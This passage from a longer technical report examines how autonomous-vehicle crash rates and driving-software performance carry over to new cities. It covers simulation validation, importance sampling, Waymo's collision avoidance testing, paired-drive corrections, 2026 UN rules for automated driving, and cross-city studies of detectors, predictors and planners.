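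Engineers may disagree about the diagram. One may think that standing water affects both traffic and skidding, while another thinks that the recorded weather already accounts for it, and City B's upper bound depends on who is right. An analyst can calculate the bound under each diagram and report the highest. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) develops methods for partly known diagrams and derives bounds from other domains, but treats the two problems in separate parts.

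Park and Lee's bounds are for choosing between actions, which may be more attainable than certifying a crash rate. If the worst possible result of one policy is better than the best possible result of another, a decision-maker can discard the second without trying it. An operator could compare driving through snow with suspending service this way. But Park and Lee's experiments use specified causal models rather than field records.

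Bounds are most useful before the company has driven in the target city. In an experiment in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, a predictor constrained to the bounds did better than one trained only on target data when there was little of it, but the advantage disappeared as more accumulated. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) adds that guarding against the worst conceivable target can make predictions worse once some target data exist. A winter of supervised driving in City B that includes driving in snow could therefore help more than a better algorithm.

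## Simulation as the source of the evidence

A company whose cars have never driven in snow can simulate it, along with thousands of near-collisions that its fleet would take years to encounter on the road. The simulator is then the source domain, and its results have to carry over to real streets. An analyst can treat this like a transfer between two cities by putting a selection node on every mechanism that may work differently in the simulator.

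### Replay, simulation and track tests

Test methods differ in which parts of a drive are real, which are recordings and which are models.

| Kind of test | Sensor data | Other road users | The car's motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recorded on an earlier drive | Repeat their recorded paths | Modelled |
| Reactive simulation | Often left out | Modelled, and respond to the car | Modelled |
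| Sensor simulation | Generated | Recorded or modelled | Modelled |
| Track test | Real | Test drivers and dummies following a plan | Real |

In log replay, engineers feed a recording of an earlier drive to new software and watch what it does. Reactive simulation replaces the recorded road users with models that respond to the car. Engineers often leave out camera input in such tests and give the planning software the exact position of every object. This saves computing time but assumes perfect perception.

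Sensor simulation generates what the cameras, radar and lidar would record. One approach models each sensor's range, field of view and noise. Another, neural reconstruction, trains a network on a logged drive to show the same street from positions the camera never occupied. A learned world model is a network trained on many drives that generates the next moments of a scene, given what the car does. It can produce situations nobody has recorded, but its road users behave like those in its training data, so a model trained in Phoenix will tend to generate drivers who behave like those in Phoenix.

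On a track, the team can stage an actual collision only with something that the car can hit safely.

### Why replay fails when the car departs from the log

Replay is accurate as long as the new software drives as the old software did. If it brakes a second earlier, the recorded images no longer match the car's position, and the other road users carry on as if it hadn't braked. The driver behind had no reason to slow down in the recording, so in the replay he runs into the car. The engineers would count a rear-end collision that a real driver would probably have avoided.

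Replay can also hide a danger. Suppose a van in the recording gave way because the car kept moving. If the new software hesitates, the recorded van still gives way and the outcome looks safe. On the street, both might have hesitated and then moved off at the same time.

In replay, other road users behave as they did in the recording, whatever the car does. This removes the arrow in the causal diagram from the car's action to their behaviour.

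*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how much the simulated behaviour of other road users matters. It compared two simulations of junction scenes from nuPlan, a public driving dataset. In one, other road users followed fixed paths. In the other, which took more computing power, they reacted to the car. The correlation between the two simulations was about 0.43 for one safety measure, how often the car came within a second of a collision. The fixed-path simulation therefore accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in that measure in the reactive one (0.43² ≈ 0.18).

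*Pseudo-simulation* is meant to provide the benefits of reactive simulation with less computation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the method's results correlate strongly with those of reactive simulation, and that it captures how a car recovers from its own errors better than fixed-path tests do. But both this study and the nuPlan comparison measure one simulation against another, and the pseudo-simulation paper explicitly makes no claim about performance on real roads.

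Waymo (2020) used simulation to estimate what would have happened if safety operators had not taken over, and the same difficulty affects those estimates. After a takeover, the log contains only what happened with the human driving, so a model has to predict how other road users would have responded to the ADS.

### The simulator's selection nodes

A selection node on the sensor data represents the possibility that simulated images are easier or harder to interpret than real ones. If the software detects a simulated pedestrian 0.3 seconds sooner than it would a real one, a car travelling at 30 mph has 4 more metres to brake. Engineers can measure this error by recording a scene, recreating it in the simulator and running the same detection software on both versions. They also have to model delays in the car's computer. Waymo's simulator doesn't run in real time, so its engineers make each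 software module take as long as it does in the slowest 5 per cent of cases on the road (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*).

Simulated road users may be more polite or predictable than real ones. A team can check this by comparing how often simulated drivers cut in, yield or brake with how often drivers do so in roadside video from the target city. Matching these averages isn't enough, because many conflicts start with an unusual driver. In part of the pseudo-simulation test, the other road users keep strictly to centreline paths, so none of them drifts out of its lane.

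Errors in a simulator's model of vehicle dynamics affect how quickly the simulated car stops or turns. On a level road, braking distance is roughly v² / (2μg), where v is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 30 mph, a simulated car stops in about 13 metres if μ is set to 0.7. If the real road is wet and μ is 0.5, the car needs about 18 metres, and after 13 metres it is still moving at about 16 mph. Braking tests on a similar surface would reveal the error.

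The choice of scenarios needs a selection node because engineers choose what happens in a simulator but not what happens on the street. A scenario missing from the simulator's library adds nothing to the estimated crash rate, however dangerous it is. A team can measure this gap by collecting new traffic conflicts in the target city and counting how many have no counterpart in the library.

Finally, the simulator needs an injury model, which converts the speed and angle of an impact into a probability of injury, usually based on past crashes. The model may be wrong for a city with older pedestrians or heavier vehicles. Analysts can compare its predictions with police or hospital records, but a mismatch doesn't show which part of the simulation is wrong. Davis and Gao, for example, attributed such a mismatch to how their simulated drivers braked, not to the injury model.

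A team without road data can at least run the same test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) does this for a lane-keeping system. The same test can pass in one simulator and fail in another, so the method searches for failures that occur in all of them and trains a classifier to predict where their results will differ. This reduces false alarms caused by errors specific to one simulator. But simulators can share an error, and a failure that appears in only one of them may still be real.

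### From scenario results to a crash rate

To turn scenario results into a crash rate, an analyst multiplies how often each scenario occurs in the target city by the probability that the ADS crashes in it:

crash rate in the target = Σ_s f*(s) × p(s)

Here f*(s) is the number of times scenario s occurs per million miles in the target, and p(s) is the share of simulated runs of s that end in a crash. This is a transport formula with the simulator as the source. The following numbers are invented.

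| Scenario | Times per million miles in the target | Crash probability in simulation | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle | 200 | 0.002 | 0.4 |
| Another car cuts in | 3,000 | 0.0004 | 1.2 |
| Another driver runs a red light | 20 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 2.2 |

An error in either factor changes that scenario's contribution in proportion. If pedestrians step out 400 times per million miles instead of 200, their contribution doubles to 0.8 and the total becomes 2.6. If the frequency is right but the true crash probability is 0.006 because the simulated pedestrians were too easy to see, the contribution triples to 1.2 and the total becomes 3.0. If both factors are wrong, the errors multiply, so the contribution is six times as large, at 2.4, and the total is 4.2, nearly twice the original estimate.

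Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so a correct total for one city is only weak evidence that the factors are correct. Omitting a scenario always lowers the total. If cars also pull out of driveways 500 times per million miles, with a 0.001 probability of a crash each time, the estimate leaves out 0.5 crashes per million miles.

The frequencies have sampling errors of their own. In 100,000 supervised miles, the test team would expect about 20 pedestrians stepping out, 300 cut-ins and only 2 drivers running a red light. If these counts vary independently, as rare events do, the standard error of the total is

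√(0.4²/20 + 1.2²/300 + 0.6²/2) ≈ 0.44

Over 90 per cent of the variance comes from the red-light scenario, because two events are too few to establish how often it happens. Running it a million times in the simulator would estimate its crash probability precisely but leave the uncertainty about its frequency unchanged. Roadside cameras at the target city's junctions would help far more.

### Importance sampling of rare events

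Even in a simulator, most runs end without a crash. Suppose that one cut-in in 1,000 is very tight, and that the simulated ADS crashes in 40 per cent of these and never in the others. The crash probability per cut-in is then 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004, as in the table. If the engineers draw cut-ins at their natural frequency, 100,000 runs will produce about 40 crashes, and the standard error will be about 16 per cent of the estimate.

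*Importance sampling* speeds this up by drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and giving each one less weight. A cut-in described by x has probability q*(x) in the target, and the engineers draw it with probability g(x), so its weight is q*(x) / g(x). The estimated crash probability is the sum of the weights of all runs that crash, divided by the total number of runs. On average, this estimate equals the true crash probability in the simulation because the weights offset the oversampling.

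Suppose the engineers make half of 1,000 runs tight. About 200 runs will crash, each with a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated crash probability per run is 200 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0004. The standard error is about 6 per cent of that estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 625,000 runs for the same precision.

The result still applies only to the simulator. If the real car crashes in 80 per cent of tight cut-ins because its brakes respond more slowly than the simulated ones, the true probability is 0.0008. Both sampling methods will converge on 0.0004, though importance sampling will do so sooner. Oversampling the wrong cases can also mislead engineers. If the ADS sometimes crashes when a slow lorry cuts in with plenty of room, and engineers sample few such cases, the estimate may look precise but be too low.

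With importance sampling, engineers can reuse the runs for another city by changing the weights. If 3 cut-ins in 1,000 are tight in the new city, each crash gets a weight of 0.006, and the same 200 crashes give a crash probability of 0.0012. This assumes that a tight cut-in is equally dangerous in both cities.

### Waymo's collision avoidance testing

Before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, Waymo put its software through a programme called collision avoidance testing. Kusano and colleagues' 2022 account shows how Waymo used scenarios from one place to prepare for another.

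The programme covers conflicts in which someone else does something surprising and the ADS has to brake or swerve urgently. It doesn't cover sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately. The engineers started with the scenarios they had built for their existing service in Chandler and other suburbs of Phoenix. They dropped those that no longer applied, such as ones involving roundabouts, then used data from test vehicles to look for situations that were new or more common in the dense cities.

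The test vehicles met 8 to 9 times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix as in the suburbs, and scooter and skateboard riders passed close to the car at speed 17 times as often. A ten-second window with more than 20 pedestrians was 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in the suburbs. The engineers added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider swerves out of a crosswalk, and a person jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

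They usually staged a conflict on a track, recorded the sensor data and replayed it in simulation. They could make the conflict more urgent by changing the speeds and positions of the other participants in the recording. For scenes that were too dangerous or impractical to stage, they generated the sensor data. Because light fog was within the operational design domain, they ran the whole set again with simulated fog.

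For each scenario, the engineers compared the ADS with a model of a human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The model driver is always sober and never looks away, unlike any real population of drivers. Its response time is based on data from human drivers and depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds. The simulator tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then uses the best of the three outcomes, although a real driver would have to choose one. Waymo also requires faster responses in the comparison for pedestrians and cyclists than in the comparison for vehicles. In an earlier Waymo study of reconstructed fatal crashes, the model driver prevented 84 per cent of the serious injury risk when it replaced the driver who was responding to the other driver's mistake.

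The engineers counted collisions and serious injury events. An event counted as serious if the probability of a serious injury reached 5 per cent for crashes between vehicles, 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians, or 10 per cent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The collision count excluded impacts confined to the rear of the car and impacts while it was stationary. The engineers also ignored any later crash with a third party, because estimating that risk would have meant predicting how bystanders react.

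The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent with pedestrians or cyclists and 52 per cent with vehicles. Waymo divided them into 35 groups by type of conflict and required the ADS to do at least as well as the model driver in each group, on both counts. Kusano and colleagues report that it passed but don't give the numbers of collisions, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

The scenarios have no weights for how often they occur, so the test does not yield a crash rate. The missing weights can also affect the comparison with the model driver. In an invented example, one group has 100 scenarios with a pedestrian behind a parked car and 100 with a pedestrian leaving a crowd.

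| | Parked car (100) | Crowd (100) | Collisions in the test | Collision rate if crowds are four times as common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | 10 | 30 | 40 | 26% |
| Model driver | 25 | 20 | 45 | 21% |

The ADS passes the test with 40 collisions to the model driver's 45, but it would do worse than the model driver in a city where the crowd scenario is four times as common as the other scenario. The engineers could have used Waymo's pedestrian counts to weight the scenarios by how common they are, but they used the counts only to decide which scenarios to add.

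In one of the three checks on the method that Kusano and colleagues report, engineers ran the full evaluation about ten times with the same software. The scores rarely changed by more than 1.5 percentage points for collisions or 0.6 for serious injuries. This shows that the simulator is consistent, but not that it is accurate.

Before each new driverless operation, the engineers also repeat about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software. They require at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. They also check that the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs, which would mean it brakes no earlier. These checks are a sensible guard against a simulator that makes the car look safer than it is. But the real car may hit its target, so the team can use only soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, and the 52 per cent of scenarios with other vehicles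 had no equivalent check.

In the most informative check, the engineers tested the library's coverage against 419 events from supervised driving. In each event, a safety operator took over, and simulation showed that the ADS would otherwise have collided while responding to someone else's action. The library had no counterpart for 106 of the events, or 25 per cent. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unusual way. The engineers added scenarios for the missing events, but they would need a new batch of events to measure how much coverage had improved. The gaps are a warning for any company that plans to use a scenario library in a new city, because Waymo had already expanded this one for that purpose.

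Even a correct simulation result can be hard to interpret. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software release had more collisions than the previous one. The new release braked early and hard where the old one had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted the release, which still met the criterion.

### Correcting a simulator with paired drives

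A team that can make a few drives in the target city can use them to correct its simulator. The team recreates each real drive in simulation, compares the two results, and applies what it learns to a much larger set of simulated drives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ADS passes too close to another vehicle in 12 of 100 real drives through City B's junctions, and in 8 of 100 simulated copies of those drives. In 5,000 further simulated drives, it does so 10 per cent of the time. The simulator undercounts close passes, showing 8 where there were 12. The 100 real drives were also slightly easier than average, since their simulated rate was 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the 5,000 further drives. The corrected estimate is 12 + (10 − 8) = 14 per cent.

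Luo and colleagues, most of them at the chipmaker NVIDIA, use a general version of this calculation called *control variates*:

estimate = F̄ + β × (Ḡ_extra − Ḡ_paired)

F̄ is the average real result, Ḡ_paired is the average simulated result for the same drives, and Ḡ_extra is the average for the additional simulated drives. The factor β, which was 1 in the example, sets how strongly the simulated results adjust the real ones. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

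(Var(F) / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

where n is the number of paired drives, k the number of additional simulated drives and ρ the correlation between real and simulated results. A constant bias does no harm. If every simulated distance is 2 metres too long, the error cancels out when the analyst subtracts one simulated average from the other. The benefit depends on whether drives with worse real results also have worse simulated ones.

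In their road test, Luo and colleagues estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle at junctions. They used 138 real drives, each paired with a simulated one, and 781 additional simulated drives. The simulator reconstructs logged scenes. Real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995, and adding simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9 per cent compared with using the real drives alone. Reaching the same precision without simulation would have taken 807 real drives. On curvy roads, with 75 pairs, the reduction was 69.5 per cent.

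Those correlations are probably a favourable case. The simulator reconstructed scenes the cars had driven and used the same driving policy, so the simulated car was unlikely to depart from the log. New software would depart from it more often.

Luo and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot. The correlation between real and simulated errors in its speed was only 0.07, and the correction barely reduced the variance. They then used 50 of their 200 paired trials to train a model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and they calculated that 145 paired trials would then give the same precision as 200 trials without the correction. A team can therefore sometimes make a poor simulator useful, but it has to use some of its real data to do so.

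*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a closely related method, *prediction-powered inference*, to robots. This method also needs a small set of trials with both a real and a simulated result, plus a larger set of simulations. Because the simulator runs a copy of the real scene, the paired results also correct for flaws in the copying, provided that the team makes the copies for the larger set in the same way.

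Both the paired and the additional drives must come from the conditions the claim is about. Luo and colleagues assume that all the drives are independent draws from the target distribution, but acknowledge that teams often collect "interesting" or safety-critical scenes instead. In the City B example, if the team had chosen the 5,000 simulated drives for their difficulty and 30 per cent had close passes, the formula would have given 12 + (30 − 8) = 34 per cent.

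Crashes are harder to estimate because 138 real drives will almost certainly include none. Every real result would then be zero, and the data would contain no information about how simulated crashes relate to real ones. The formula would return a crash rate of zero with an apparent standard error of zero. For now, the method works for common measurements such as distances, and an analyst has to justify separately any inference from distances to crashes. Luo and colleagues also point out that they estimate averages, while safety often depends on the worst cases.

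### Why validation in one city is not enough

Suppose a company validates its simulator against the 50 million miles from City A in the earlier three-strata example. All the numbers are invented.

| Stratum | Real crashes per million miles | Simulated crashes per million miles | Share of miles in A | Share of miles in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 2 | 2.2 | 70% | 45% |
| Dry, night | 4 | 4.0 | 25% | 25% |
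| Rain | 8 | 5.2 | 5% | 30% |
| Overall, City A | 2.8 | 2.8 | | |
| Overall, City B | 4.3 | 3.55 | | |

The simulator predicts City A's overall rate exactly, but only because two errors cancel out in that city's weather. It overestimates the rate on dry days and greatly underestimates it in rain. In City B, where rain is six times as common, the prediction is 17 per cent too low.

Correcting the simulator with paired real and simulated drives from City A wouldn't help if the analyst used only the overall average error, which is zero in that city. The company has to compare real and simulated results within each stratum. That requires enough paired drives in the rain, and it rarely rains in City A.

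Validation by stratum may not be enough, because the simulator's errors may differ between the two cities. Engineers often tune the models of other road users to local recordings, so a model of how City A's drivers behave in rain can be accurate for City A but wrong for City B. The parts that represent the car itself, such as its brakes and sensors, are more likely to carry over as long as the vehicle is the same.

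Waymo checks these more portable parts with track tests before each new operation. The tests can't check how local people behave, because the test team controls how the dummies move. To check local behavior, a company needs recordings from the target city, ideally ones it did not use to tune the simulator.

### Official requirements for simulators

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions under separate international agreements. A summary of the final amendments by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) suggests that one version is UN Regulation No. 185. The other is a global technical regulation. UNECE's *ADS* (2026) reports that the parties to the second agreement established it by consensus on June 24, with the United States, China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom in favour.

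Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect within about a month of adoption. The secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles gave January 2027 in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. His date is probably more reliable.

According to WAM, the rules require manufacturers to support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and road trials, and to ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. UNECE reports that a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the manufacturer's safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Much therefore depends on how well a manufacturer argues that its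 simulator is good enough, and on how closely the authorities examine that argument.

The UN working party is preparing guidance on how to assess simulators. This guidance will explain the rules without adding obligations. It was still a draft in spring 2026, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) scheduled a revised version for September. The European Commission's research centre, JRC, has issued technical guidance on assessing the credibility of virtual testing tools for the EU's rules on automated vehicles.

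In October 2026, ISO (2026) published a scheme for qualifying the virtual test environments in which companies evaluate automated driving systems. It covers the environment as a whole, whether or not the software's actions affect what happens next in the simulation, but not the validation of individual simulation models. A company that follows it would therefore still need separate evidence for sensors and the other mechanisms marked by the simulator's selection nodes.

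Regulators are also discussing whether simulation could replace physical tests in vehicle rules more generally. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that most participants at a May 2026 workshop wanted to build on the new rules for automated driving. They had not yet agreed on levels of credibility, how to treat uncertainty, or safety margins. An analyst would need answers on the last two before an authority could accept a simulated crash rate with a stated error.

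UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to an agreement that lets companies sell vehicles produced in one member country in the others without further controls, according to The Korea Herald. The United States, Canada and China are not parties to it, and the agreement they used for their version does not provide for mutual recognition. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities would also apply to authorities in countries that receive approved vehicles. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to UNECE. A country could therefore admit cars based partly on simulations that a foreign authority had assessed, with models of other road users that engineers had tuned to foreign traffic.

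## Tests of driving software in unfamiliar cities

Researchers can study how a new city affects driving software by training the software on recordings from some cities and testing it on recordings from others. The tests cover perception (finding the objects around the car), prediction (forecasting where other road users will go) and planning (choosing the car's own path).

These experiments use research models, which learn from much less data than the systems in commercial service. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) assembled what was then the largest public dataset for training models to predict vehicle movements, with 1,337 hours of driving from 15 cities. Waymo's 4,000 cars would record that much in 20 minutes if they were all on the road.

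A score can fall in a new city because the inputs differ, as when the streets are narrower or the sensors are a different type. It can also fall because other road users behave differently, or because the same situation calls for a different response, such as keeping left instead of right.

### A Boston planner in Singapore

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a planner to imitate human drivers in Boston and tested it in simulated Singapore traffic. They used 3,200 nine-second scenes from the nuPlan dataset for training and 800 for the test. The simulator gave the planner the positions of nearby vehicles and lanes, so perception errors could not affect the results.

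The Boston planner reached its destination in time in 42 per cent of attempts. A planner trained the same way on Singapore drivers did so in only 55 per cent, so the change of city explains only part of the Boston planner's poor result. The researchers attribute the local planner's modest score to the small number of training examples, since learning by imitation needs a lot of data. Even the human drivers' routes, converted into the coarse steps the planner uses, succeeded only 88 per cent of the time.

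Their method, NOMAD, adapts the Boston planner without any recordings of Singapore drivers:

1. Build a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, and place cars and destinations on it at random.
2. Put a copy of the planner in every car and let the copies practise together. Each earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
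3. Penalise the planner for abandoning actions that the original Boston version made likely. This preserves human-like driving wherever the new map doesn't require something else.

After a billion practice steps, the success rate was between 87 and 94 per cent, depending on which stage of training the researchers selected. The driving also became more like that of Singapore's human drivers. The researchers then compared this with a planner trained from scratch on Singapore's map, without the penalty in step 3. That planner reached nearly all its destinations but drove less like a human than the adapted one. When the Boston planner practised in Boston instead, it improved much less in Singapore, so extra practice alone did not explain the adapted planner's gains.

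| Result in Singapore | Boston planner, unchanged | After practice on Singapore's map |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road, with or without a collision | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Collided without leaving the road | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% |

Most of the improvement came from keeping the car on the road, which suggests that unfamiliar street layouts caused much of the trouble. The correct way to drive also differed between the cities. In the reverse test, a planner trained in Singapore kept to the left in Boston, and one of its cars hit another car head-on.

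Every moving vehicle in the main test ran the same planner, so the 94 per cent success rate doesn't show how the planner would cope with Singapore's human drivers. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that a map can't capture local driving customs, and they don't claim that the planner is ready for the road.

*Planning with Adaptive World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) uses nuPlan logs from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore to model how traffic in each city reacts to the car. Planners that used reactive traffic models scored higher in simulation, but by 1.74 per cent at most. Local behaviour may matter more in rare, contested situations, which have little effect on the average score.

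### Forecasts of other drivers

Feng and colleagues trained a prediction model called AutoBot on 10,000 samples from one nuPlan city at a time and tested it in three cities. The error in the table is the distance in metres between a vehicle's actual position after six seconds and the nearest of the model's six forecasts, plus a penalty of up to 1 if it gave that forecast a low probability.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
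|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

In every city, the locally trained model did best. Feng and colleagues attribute the Singapore model's poor average to traffic keeping left there. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Boston model did worse in Pittsburgh, where traffic keeps right as it does in Boston, than in Singapore. But the Pittsburgh model did almost as well in Boston as the local one. Perhaps most situations that occur in Boston also occur in Pittsburgh, but Pittsburgh has others that are rare in Boston.

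A higher prediction error can mean that drivers in the new city behave differently on the same kind of street, or that they behave the same way on kinds of street that were not in the model's training data. To tell which, an analyst would have to compare the errors on matching street layouts in both cities. A selection node on road users' habits is needed only if behaviour differs. If only the layouts differ, the node belongs on road type, which a company can survey before it launches.

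### Cars of a different size

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, an early study of perception, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested detectors that locate cars from lidar data. One dataset, KITTI, was recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather, and another, from Waymo, was recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco.

The detector draws a three-dimensional box around each car. A detection counts as correct only if the volume shared by the drawn box and the true box is more than 70 per cent of the volume they cover together. The table gives average precision for unobstructed cars within 30 metres. This is a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses cars or reports cars that aren't there.

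| Detector | Tested on the US data | Tested on the German data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in the test country | 85.3 | 82.5 |
| Trained in the other country | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| The same, after a correction for car size | 53.3 | 48.7 |
| The same, after fine-tuning on 10 labelled local scenes | 70.9 | 67.0 |

The foreign detectors found most of the cars but drew boxes of the wrong size. When the researchers lowered the required overlap below 40 per cent, the US-trained detector did about as well on the German data as the German-trained one. When they corrected the size of each box the German-trained detector drew, its score on the US data rose from 11.9 to 77.1. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a truck about 5 metres long, and in Germany it was a 4-metre compact car.

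The scoring rule counts a modest error in size as a complete miss. Suppose a car is 5 metres long, and the detector's box is 4 metres long and 10 per cent too small in both width and height. Even if the box lies entirely inside the true one, the overlap is only 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65 per cent.

To correct for car size, the researchers stretched or shrank the cars in the training data by the average difference between the two countries and trained the detector a little longer. This requires no labelled local scenes, since the averages could come from vehicle registrations or sales figures. When they instead added the difference to the detector's finished boxes, the score on the German data fell to 3.9. The detector had already partly adjusted to the smaller cars, so the addition overcorrected.

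Lidar measures only the side of a car that faces it, so the detector estimates where the far end is from the sizes of cars in its training data. The selection node therefore points to car size. If both fleets used the same lidar, a car of a given size would reflect the laser the same way for both.

These public datasets differ in their sensors as well as their locations. *GBlobs* (2025) reports that each lidar's pattern of points biases a detector towards the data it was trained on. *3DLabelProp* (2025) separates changes of sensor from changes in what objects look like and in which objects are present. It shows two scans recorded at the same moment by different lidars, which look noticeably different. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) isolates the effect of the sensor by recording each simulated scene with two camera arrangements on the same vehicle. A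 company that sends identical cars to a new city avoids the part of the performance gap caused by sensors, so comparisons between public datasets may exaggerate the effect of place.

Later methods adapt detectors without local labels. *MonoCT* (2025) moves a camera-based detector from US data to KITTI using about 39,500 unlabelled images. On one measure, which compares boxes as seen from above, the adapted detector keeps at least 83 per cent of the score for cars that it would have with full training on the target data. In *RoAD Benchmark*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran lidar tests across three datasets and found limited transfer for objects other than vehicles, so a good result for cars doesn't show that a detector will find pedestrians.

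### End-to-end models

An end-to-end model turns camera images, sometimes with other sensor data, into a path for the car, and developers train it as a single system. Many cross-city tests use nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. These tests are usually *open-loop*, meaning that the model produces a path from a recording but doesn't control a car. The path error is the average distance between this path and the one the human driver took. The collision rate is the share of the model's paths that would hit a recorded object.

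In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SparseDrive only on the Boston recordings. They tested it in three districts of Singapore, before and after letting it adapt during the test.

| Test area | Path error | After adapting | Collision rate | After adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
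| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

Collision rates differed nearly as much between districts of one city as between cities. The rate in Holland Village was five times the rate in Queenstown, so an analyst who had tested only in Queenstown would have underestimated it.

The adaptation uses no labels. After each frame, the method adjusts a tiny fraction of the model's parameters to make its detections more confident and to bring the path it planned earlier closer to where the car went. It discards any adjustment that worsens this agreement. A human was driving in these recordings, so the method was in effect correcting the model towards human behaviour. In service the car would follow its own plan, so agreement would be much weaker evidence that the plan was right.

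*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested SparseDrive in both directions with a different set-up, so its figures aren't directly comparable. The paper's own method learns a library of typical traffic situations with matching paths, and infers a path for a new scene from the most similar entries.

| SparseDrive | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.90 m, 0.17% | 1.01 m, 0.24% |
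| RoCA, using local images without recorded paths | 0.71 m, 0.13% | 0.69 m, 0.12% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on local human driving | 0.54 m, 0.11% | 0.67 m, 0.12% |
| RoCA with the same local driving data | 0.49 m, 0.10% | 0.51 m, 0.10% |

When trained and tested on both cities, the same model had a path error of 0.65 m and a collision rate of 0.14 per cent. This is the closest result in the study to training and testing a model in the same city, though the test scenes aren't the same.

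The standard nuScenes test includes both of its cities in training and testing, as *CityGen* (2026) points out, so a good result does not show that a model can handle a new city. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) measured how much familiar places can help by comparing models trained with and without the Pittsburgh scenes in another benchmark. The score, out of 100, combines collisions, staying on the road and progress. Two models that use sensors scored about 11 points higher in Pittsburgh if they had trained there. A model without sensor input gained only 3.3 points, which suggests that much of the advantage came from learning what the city looks like.

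### Copying a driver and driving

In a *closed-loop* test, the software drives a simulated car, and each decision affects what happens next. Results can differ sharply from those of open-loop tests. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) took a planner trained only in Las Vegas and tested it in Singapore, Boston and Pittsburgh. Its open-loop score fell by 53.8 per cent. Its closed-loop score fell by 35.1 per cent when other road users followed their recorded paths and by 41.5 per cent when they reacted. The planner did worst in Singapore, which the paper attributes to left-hand traffic.

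A planner's open-loop results can improve while its closed-loop results get worse. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, fine-tuned a planner on three nuPlan cities and tested it in the fourth. With Singapore held out, the open-loop error fell from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, but the closed-loop score also fell, from 0.858 to 0.598, and the planner left the drivable area more often. The closed-loop score fell in all four held-out cities, significantly in three.

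Their error measure helps explain this. It is the greatest sideways distance between the proposed path and the direction of the starting lane, so a car that hardly moves scores well. One adaptation method achieved a low error with paths that covered only 12 metres in eight seconds. Another produced nearly the same path in every scene, yet an analyst using this measure to judge safety would have approved both methods.

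### More data or more cities

Feng and colleagues trained a larger prediction model on three datasets together. Compared with training on nuScenes alone, this reduced its error on nuScenes from 2.86 to 2.27. Its error on Waymo's data stayed at 2.13. The combined data were both more plentiful and more varied, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two reduced the error.

They also trained AutoBot on 30,000 samples from each dataset separately. The average error over all three test sets was 4.91 for the model trained on nuScenes, 4.21 for Argoverse 2 and 3.89 for Waymo. The samples were the same size, so the difference must have come from their content. Waymo's data have about twice as many turns as the other two.

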